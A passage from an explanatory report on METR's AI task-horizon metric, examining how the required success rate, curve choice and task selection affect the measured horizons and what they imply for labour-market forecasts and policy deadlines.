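METR's figure could have supported only half of the jobless-boom scenario, which also requires rapid adoption. Barr reported that in December 2025, 17% of American businesses said they used AI, as did about 30% of those with more than 250 employees. In a survey of mostly large firms, the share was 88%, but most of the firms using AI were still experimenting or running pilots. Barr judged that research so far fitted the gradual scenario better, but he did not rule out the more extreme ones.

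His advice did not depend on a doubling time either. He said that society should start preparing for disruption to jobs while adoption was still early. On interest rates, he expected heavy investment in AI to increase demand for capital, while households that expected higher wages might save less. Both would push rates up, so he thought the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for cutting them.

News coverage gave more weight to the extreme case. In the Fortune article *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible*, Lichtenberg (2026) began with Barr's "stark warning" about the jobless boom, then acknowledged that current data suggested gradual change. Barr had called all three "stylized scenarios" and said that events might turn out differently.

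### Senate testimony on why economic effects come slowly

On 11 June 2026, the US Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI and the American economy. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, submitted a written statement titled *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026). He argued that the popular debate had run ahead of the evidence and that powerful technologies usually take decades to change an economy. The statement does not mention the task-horizon trend.

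His main example was electricity. American manufacturers began to adopt it in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s. Older factories had a large central engine that drove every machine through belts. Owners gained most from electric power only after they learned to rearrange production around it. Tractors also spread slowly. Farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted them in the 1920s, but they took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt.

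Rinehart accepted that AI already helps with particular tasks. In a study of 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% on average, and by about 34% for the least skilled. The effects are smaller across whole workplaces. Surveys of 25,000 Danish workers found average time savings of 2.8% and no measurable effect on pay or employment. Among more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States, adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no significant gain for small firms.

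In a statement to the committee, Rinehart cited some of METR's own research as evidence of AI's limits. Rinehart described a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. All four researchers who wrote up the trial also worked on METR's task-horizon paper, but Rinehart did not mention that paper's finding that task horizons were doubling every few months.

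The two findings are compatible. An agent can pass more and longer tests while an expert who uses it on familiar work loses time checking and correcting the results. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and by the time of the hearing the longest task horizon had grown from about an hour to at least 16 hours. The Danish surveys were even older, from late 2023 and 2024. Rinehart's evidence was therefore a weak guide to what the best AI of June 2026 could do for an experienced programmer. His historical argument is stronger, because it concerns how long people take to reorganise their work around a new tool, which METR does not measure.

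Barr had also given a reason to be careful with that history, citing research that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s. He thought it might spread faster than earlier technologies of its kind. Businesses can start using AI software without rebuilding a factory. But he noted that firms adopting new technology often become less productive before they become more so, which supports Rinehart's view that the gains will take time.

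Rinehart recommended that Congress plan for several scenarios, track early indicators and "stress-test assumptions", without asking it either to regulate AI or to leave it alone. Pitkeathley had requested almost the same thing in the Lords, citing an eight-month doubling time as part of his case. Task length could be one of those indicators, and the Council of Economic Advisers had already used it as one. Rinehart preferred new data on how ideas, skills and workers move between universities and firms, because existing statistics show whether people have jobs but not whether AI has changed the work they do.

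## What is lost when the success rate is left out

The task horizon of a single AI agent can be one hour, 12 minutes or 18 seconds, depending on whether the agent has to succeed 50%, 80% or 99% of the time. These values belong to the invented model from the first section, which has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.6. They come from rearranging METR's success curve to give the task length t at which an agent succeeds with probability p:

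t = h · 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and p/(1 − p) is the number of successes for each failure. At an 80% success rate that number is 4, and ln 4 divided by 0.6 is 2.3, so the tasks have to be 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. At 99% the number is 99, so the tasks have to be 7.7 doublings shorter, or about 1/200 as long.

A lower standard lengthens the horizon in the same way. The invented model succeeds 20% of the time at tasks of about five hours.

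### Measured gaps between 50% and 80%

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10% |
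| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | 25% at most |

All these figures originally come from METR, which used its original suite for the models up to Opus 4.5 and TH1.1 for the other two. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord quotes the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A forum post by tdo, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), gives the pairs for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the pair for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 follows from adjusted values in METR's March note, and Naam puts the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at four hours.

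How much Opus 4.5 improved on GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier, depends on the success rate used. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

Part of that contrast probably comes from METR's fitted curve, which a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten. A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR removed such failures from the results for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lengthened the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and shortened their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times for tasks also lower 80% horizons. METR's rough correction for these errors would lengthen those horizons by about 20%, though METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 50%.

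METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on held-out tasks. The curve that predicted best gave every model the same slope, which suggests that much of the variation in the table's last column is noise. With that slope, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. A fifth is therefore a better rule of thumb for today's models than a tenth, the ratio that METR's standard fit gives for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

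### What a 50% success rate means

The 50% is an average over many tasks, and an agent does not have even odds on each of them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian based on METR's repeated runs of the same model on the same task. The runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

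Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. That length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so real agents are much more consistent than they would be if every task of a given length had the same odds. In that case, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require 84% success on each run, which the invented model reaches only on tasks nearly seven times shorter than its 50% horizon.

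Consistency also limits how much an agent gains by trying again. An agent with independent, even odds on every attempt at every task would complete about 97% of tasks within five attempts. An agent that always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at another third, and has even odds on the rest would also complete half of all tasks on the first attempt, but only about 66% within five, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. However, an employer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes could safely delegate those, even though its average success rate is 50%.

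An average of this kind can also differ a lot from the agent's chances on a typical task. At success rates above 50%, a few unusually hard tasks pull the average down. Zhao reports that another analyst, Jonas Moss, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The 80% horizon then changed by about a factor of ten, depending on whether it was based on the average success rate or on the typical task.

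### Ord's constant-failure model

Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The probability of success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

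Ord converts horizons between success rates by dividing the logarithms of the rates. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

If a model fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Ord compared this ratio with the 0.25 that METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered the difference within the margin of error. Later models fit less well. A constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR reported 27. For Mythos Preview it implies at least five hours, while Naam's figure is four. However, METR reads its 80% horizons off its own fitted curve, whose slope can adjust to match any pair of 50% and 80% horizons, so the comparison favours METR's curve.

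A better test came from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

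For the invented model with a one-hour horizon, the three curves give these task lengths:

| Required success rate | METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 hours | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4 hours 4 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
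| 99% | 18 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

At an 80% success rate, the time horizons from METR's curve and the Weibull curve differ by about a factor of two, and at 99% by a factor of 17. METR's results are not enough to determine which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven. He estimated that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

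A falling failure rate across the whole suite also doesn't prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The agent would then succeed at 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would fall from 45% to 20%. The decline is slower in the mixed suite because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the group with the four-hour half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that METR's success curves cannot rule it out.

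Zhao then used repeated runs to look for a falling failure rate within tasks and found no evidence of one. For the five leading models on the original suite, the results suggested a rising rate, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found that failures become more frequent as steps accumulate. Several hours of good work are therefore not enough reason to relax supervision of an agent.

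### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

According to METR's January note on the measure's limits, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. Even a perfect score on 300 tasks therefore only just supports the claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

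Running the same tasks more often would not help, because the suite might lack the kind of task the agent fails. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR finds short tasks harder to design and to time reliably.

Faulty tasks are an even bigger problem. If 2% of a suite's tasks are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the scoring, a perfect agent scores 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. The same faults have little effect on the 50% horizon. For a model with the same slope as the invented one, a horizon read directly from the results would be too short by about 5% at a 50% success rate, 11% at 80% and 45% at 95%.

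### Marcus's objection and the replies to it

Marcus argues that reliability is the central problem with generative AI, and that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He adds that without data at 95% or 99% success, nobody knows whether progress at those levels will continue.

METR agrees with much of this. In its January note, it warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating, because failures are costly or hard to detect.

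One reply is that reliable performance has also improved, though from a lower starting point. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The 80% horizon grew from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four hours for Mythos Preview, 14 months later. That sixteenfold increase is somewhat inflated, because METR changed its task suite between the two measurements and its March correction generally raised 80% horizons. Still, Marcus accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape.

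The matching doubling times are weaker evidence than they appear, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. METR's January note calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. No measurement at 99% supports this, though it is plausible. In Ord's original model, for example, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

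Even if the horizons at all success rates double at the same pace, those at higher success rates reach a given task length much later. With a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by nearly four years if the failure rate is constant, and by four and a half years on METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. With a four-month doubling time, these delays shrink to about two years and two and a half years. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason to expect dependable automation later than the 50% chart suggests, but not to expect that it won't come.

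Ord points out that METR chose 50% for its headline figure mainly because that level is the easiest to estimate robustly. Passes and failures are both common at that level, and a few faulty tasks barely change the estimate. That advantage disappears when the suite has too few tasks that are hard for a model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, and only five of the suite's tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

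An agent that succeeds half the time can also be useful if someone checks its work. A commenter on Marcus's post pointed out that developers already use coding agents this way, keeping the good results and discarding the rest, but that the same success rate would be a disaster if the output went straight to customers. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its one-hour tasks and a person redoes the failures. The person saves time on average if checking each result takes less than 30 minutes. At 80% success, the limit rises to 48 minutes. This assumes that the person notices every failure and that failed attempts leave nothing to clean up. METR expects more capable agents to fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take longer to fix.

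Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker needs only one success. Someone who tries to break into 100 companies and fails at 80 has still broken into 20.

### Which success rate suits which policy question

The 50% horizon is usually the best measure of the pace of progress at the leading companies, because it has the most precise long-term record. Descriptions of the newest models should also give the 80% horizon, since a 50% figure close to the length of the suite's longest tasks may be little more than a lower bound.

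Claims that AI can do work unsupervised should rest on at least the 80% horizon, and often on a much stricter one. The Council of Economic Advisers made such a claim when it wrote that AI could manage larger projects "on its own". The reader who commented on Marcus's post put the standard for autonomous commercial use at 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field. No task horizon exists at those success rates, so anyone writing an honest briefing on job losses has to say that this evidence is missing.

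A 50% success rate is a reasonable standard for estimating how much AI speeds up people who check its work, but the time they spend checking matters as much as the horizon. Fixing the task length and reporting the success rate may be clearer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* does this for research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Reporting the rates makes it clear that the agents still failed more often than they succeeded.

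For misuse, the relevant success rate may be well below 50%. AISI concentrates on the 80% horizon for cyber tasks, which suits comparisons between models but understates the threat from attackers who can try repeatedly and lose little when they fail. The invented model's 20% horizon is 25 times as long as its 80% horizon. An attacker who would be locked out after one failure needs a more reliable agent, so the relevant success rate also depends on how well the target detects failed attempts.

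A hospital or a benefits office that wants to automate decisions may need an error rate far below 1%, and METR's suite cannot show whether an agent meets that standard. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* advises organisations to measure reliability on their own tasks. A benefits office could run the agent on several thousand past cases, including the rare and awkward ones, and have experienced staff check its decisions.

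## What is lost when the choice of tasks is left out

The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. The tasks in METR's 2025 suite cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues note that none of them requires using a mouse, or cooperating or competing with anyone. A reader of the Council's statement could reasonably have taken "tasks" to mean a much wider range of work, including drafting a contract or running a payroll.

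A different choice of tasks could change how long the horizon is, how fast it grows, or both. The length matters most for judging what AI can do now, and the growth rate for judging how soon that will change. There is strong evidence that many other kinds of work would give much shorter horizons. The evidence on growth is mixed, and for most jobs there is hardly any.

### What real work has that the tests lack

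Scoring every task with a program is cheap and consistent, but it excludes most work whose quality is a matter of opinion. A program can check whether a script converts a data file correctly, but not whether a briefing answers the question the minister had in mind. Task designers therefore have to fix the goals in advance, so an agent seldom needs to decide what a good result would be.

Few of METR's tasks require an agent to ration a limited resource, such as money or guesses. Very few penalize a single mistake, partly because METR also pays people to attempt the tasks, and an early mistake that ruined a long attempt would waste the fee. The test environment also usually changes only when the agent acts, whereas in an office a colleague may change the file or the deadline while someone is still working.

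Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may shift halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

METR had already seen agents struggle with some of these things. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models, given the tasks' length, involved guessing a hidden function when each probe counted against the agent. The instructions for another task pointed agents to a file on the same machine that explained how to use an interface, but even the agents that succeeded typically guessed first and opened the file only after an error. These models were released no later than early 2025, so newer ones may behave better.

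### How much messiness lowers success

METR uses "messiness" to describe task features such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and the need for real-time coordination. Two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 of these features, each of which adds one point to a task's messiness score. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

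Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that continued beyond the range METR tested, agents' success rate on a research paper with a score of 9 would be about 47 percentage points lower than on an average test task of the same length. An agent that succeeded at the test task half the time would nearly always fail at the paper. This is only an illustration, because the relationship can't remain a straight line down to zero. METR also chose the 16 features partly because it expected them to be difficult for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates their effect.

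A measured horizon can also understate what an agent can do when the work is precisely specified. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) from precise specifications. The results were imperfect, but a person would have needed weeks or months to do the same work, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore probably better than its 12-hour horizon suggests at some precisely specified projects and much worse at many ordinary ones.

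Messiness had no visible effect on the rate of improvement. Success rates on tasks under an hour long rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. This is good evidence that agents were not stuck on the messier tasks. But even those tasks had at most half of the messiness features on METR's list, so the comparison is between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones.

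### The nine-benchmark comparison

In July 2025, METR applied its method to nine benchmarks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the fields included mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, autonomous driving, simulated robotics and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons differed by a factor of more than 100. The horizon for computer use was about two minutes, while the best software horizon was between one and two hours.

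*Where's my ten minute AGI?* helps explain why the time horizon for computer use was so low. The OSWorld benchmark consists of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed little more than 40%. Yet AI could already find information in seconds in texts that would take a person days to read. The article concludes that nobody should be surprised if some tasks much shorter than an hour remain unautomated. The scores date from 2025, so they are poor evidence of how well today's agents use a computer.

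Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. At the fast end the horizon grows 28-fold in a year, and at the slow end it grows by about 60%.

Some of that range may come from errors in the human times. Kwa and colleagues found such an error in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems from large open-source software projects. The horizon on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite for models released in 2024. But the human times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. When METR timed its contractors on four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels, the older models, which could do only easy tasks, had longer horizons than the chart shows, and growth since then has been slower than it shows.

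Comparisons between fields are less certain than comparisons between models on one task suite. Only a very large error in human completion times could turn two minutes into two hours, but a moderate error in only the short tasks can greatly change a doubling time.

### Witkin's critique

The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He credits METR with being open about its unrealistic tasks, but thinks it should have made the results for the messier half of the suite its main finding. He writes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of those tasks.

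If success on the messier tasks of under an hour rose by 40 points, the best models must have passed at least 40% of them by May 2025, so Witkin's figure may refer to longer tasks or to an earlier group of models. The messier tasks also tend to be longer, so low scores on them partly reflect their length.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another ten used public tasks without public solutions. A model that remembers a solution from its training data can pass a task without the skill the task is supposed to test.

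If tasks leaked into the models' training data, the measured horizons could be too long, and the trend could also be too steep if newer models remember more. Even a few leaked tasks could matter a great deal, because the suite has few tasks of each length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was mostly at horizons of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. METR has a partial answer from an experiment using issues from its own code, which could not have been in the training data. Three models did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, which is reassuring, although the test was tiny.

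METR recruited the 140 engineers it timed for HCAST mainly through its staff's professional networks, and got about three successful attempts per task. Witkin's harshest criticism is that it is unscientific to generalise from so few people with such similar backgrounds to all software engineers.

He is right that the sample is poor evidence of how long an average engineer would take, but it is less clear that it overstates what AI can do. Most of METR's testers had attended leading universities, and unusually able people finish faster, which makes a task count as shorter and lowers the horizons of the models that pass it. The testers' unfamiliarity with the tasks has the opposite effect. Errors common to all tasks do not change the doubling time.

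Witkin objects that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But he also reports that the fastest successful person on each task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time. On a task averaging four hours, that bonus is worth four hours' pay, while taking an extra hour earns only one. Someone who had no hope of being fastest would still gain from going slowly. Kwa and colleagues had the opposite worry, that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to better-paid tasks.

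The human data are weakest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR's testers could spend up to eight hours on a task, but their horizon, calculated in the same way as for AI, was only about an hour and a half. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the testers' pay scheme. Still, the low success rate on long tasks means that human times are least certain in the range that determines the newest models' horizons.

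METR accepts that its hours should not be read literally. On its web page of current figures, it says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because the range of tasks is narrow and METR used people new to the work. Witkin makes a strong case against treating the hours as a measure of ordinary professional work, but his objections, apart from the one about leaked answers, are weaker against the growth rate.

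### Results from real software work

The 19% slowdown that Rinehart cited in his Senate testimony was measured on a kind of work that METR's task suite leaves out. The 16 developers in METR's 2025 trial worked on open-source projects they already knew well, and METR randomly chose which of the 246 tasks they could use AI on.

METR also gave some of the trial's tasks to an agent working alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. METR reported a similar problem on a larger scale in 2026. According to the news summary *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

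Suppose that maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length. An agent that passes the tests 50% of the time would then produce acceptable work 25% of the time. Even an agent that always passed would produce acceptable work only half the time, so no agent's 50% horizon for acceptable work could be longer than zero. The rejection rate is probably lower for simple tasks, but the example shows how much a horizon can depend on who scores the work.

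Maintainers also send back code written by people, so a rejection is not always a serious failure. On one of METR's internal issues, a contractor spent nearly two hours on a fix that still needed changes before METR could use it. A person can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again, and an agent may be able to do the same.

Since that trial, METR has looked for other ways to measure speed-ups, including automated analysis of records from coding agents. In late 2026, it reported a much larger effect inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

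That estimate concerns the pace of a whole company's research, so it doesn't reverse the finding about individual developers. It also applies only to tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version.

Another METR experiment used a project with an automatic score but no known solution. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six AI models try to improve an already fast version, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively, and two older models made no real improvement.

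People needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain. METR estimated that the best agents were better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, which buys about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Two leading contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and a suite of tasks with known solutions involves little such searching.

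### Naam's comparison with company data

In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google had published how often their agents succeeded at research tasks of different lengths. Naam calculated that the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

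He compared these with horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, using METR's past results to convert scores into hours. The extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. He concluded that the gap is growing.

Much of the gap may come from whose time each side counts. METR times people who are new to a task, while the companies presumably had their own researchers in mind. Naam says newcomers could take up to ten times as long, which would reduce the gaps to about three and four times. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff, which would leave gaps of two to eight times.

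Naam's horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's are also extrapolations, not METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours. Part of his criticism therefore applies to people who extend METR's trend rather than to METR's results.

His claim about growth matters more, and it depends on the success rate. The table comes from fitting METR's success curve to OpenAI's published success rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint.

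| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to the pace METR reports for recent models, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so Naam could be right about slow growth at 80% even while the 50% horizon kept growing fast.

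The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate a curve drawn through only two points to tasks far shorter than two hours. The mix of work may also have changed. If researchers gave their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rates would understate the progress. Naam's data from Google cover a single period, so they cannot show a growth rate.

OpenAI's success rates also vary widely by type of work. They are 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the same report's rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of this variation may reflect task length, since checking on a training run is probably quicker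 than writing a complex program. But even within one company, a single horizon for "AI research" would describe few of these jobs well.

### Tasks that need judgment

The open-ended tasks in METR's update of 20 November 2026 called for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

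METR's staff design tests for a living, so they are well placed to judge the results, though they may also be unusually demanding. The news report doesn't say how many designs they saw or how designs by people would have fared under the same scrutiny. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He said much more research was needed.

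A score of zero also can't show how fast models are improving. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST too, and within five years its successors passed more than half of the tasks. Models would score zero whether they were close to producing a useful test design or very far from it.

Progress on judgment may plausibly be slower because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately. It may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then experts may disagree.

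### Whether other fields are growing as fast

METR mainly responds to doubts about its choice of tasks by saying that horizons differ between fields but grow in a similar way. On its web page, METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

If the growth rates are the same, a shorter horizon in another field only means a delay. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which take almost four years if the horizon doubles every seven months and just over two years if it doubles every four months. If the slower field doubles only every 17 months, closing the same gap takes more than nine years.

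The reply is strongest within software. Performance improved as fast on the messier half of METR's suite as on the tidier half, and OpenAI's internal results imply fast growth in the 50% horizon on real research tasks. The reply is weaker across the nine benchmarks. All the trends may be exponential, but one field's doubling time was almost seven times another's, which is hard to call "similar" even allowing for errors in the human times.

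Most of the nine benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a program can check. Their results therefore provide little evidence about work such as managing staff or deciding a benefits claim, where success is harder to define. Kwa and colleagues expected horizons to differ in fields such as law and computational biology, and suggested that later research measure agents' progress outside software.

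Most of the jobs Lord Pitkeathley was worried about when he asked ministers about the labour market are in this unmeasured group. Nobody has yet timed enough of the tasks that administrators or accountants do to find out whether their work will follow the trend for software, so an official who applies METR's doubling time to them is assuming that it will.

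## Whether the trend supports predictions and policy deadlines

An official who sets a deadline on the basis of METR's trend is relying on four premises:

1. The task horizon will keep growing at about its recent rate.
2. An agent that completes longer test tasks can also complete longer pieces of real work.
3. People will use that ability, or misuse it, soon after agents acquire it.
4. Governments, companies and workers need more time to prepare than the trend leaves them.

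METR's measurements bear mainly on the premise about growth, and they describe past growth. Many people inferred a date directly from the chart. In 2025, Marcus quoted a social media prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest" mental tasks that take over an hour, although METR had tested mostly tidy software tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* replied to readers who thought METR had confirmed that AI would be able to replace most remote workers within five years. Its author thought the study offered little evidence about such AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

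### How far away a month-long task is

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Growing from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

| Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
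|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | 5.4 | 22 months (early 2028) | 38 months (mid-2029) |
| 1.6 hours, at 50% success, if staff who know the project work ten times as fast as METR's testers | 6.7 | 27 months (mid-2028) | 47 months (early 2030) |

Each of these dates is a defensible estimate of when AI will be able to do a month's work, yet they differ by up to three years.

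Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its current level, and argues that it doesn't matter whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. This is right for small errors in the level but not for large ones. At a four-month doubling time, the difference between 12 and 16 hours moves a predicted date by less than two months, while changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves it by ten months. A tenfold error in the level, however, moves the date by 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

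The best models may have improved since then. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours. Astra came out in September 2026, and a working month is two doublings from 40 hours, so a doubling every four months would again put month-long tasks in about May 2027. This is a weak check because the week-long figure is second-hand.

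### How the 2025 trend compared with 2026

By early 2026, officials could test the seven-month doubling time against a year of new results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. A year later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours on the same task suite.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months, starting from 60 minutes |
|---|---|
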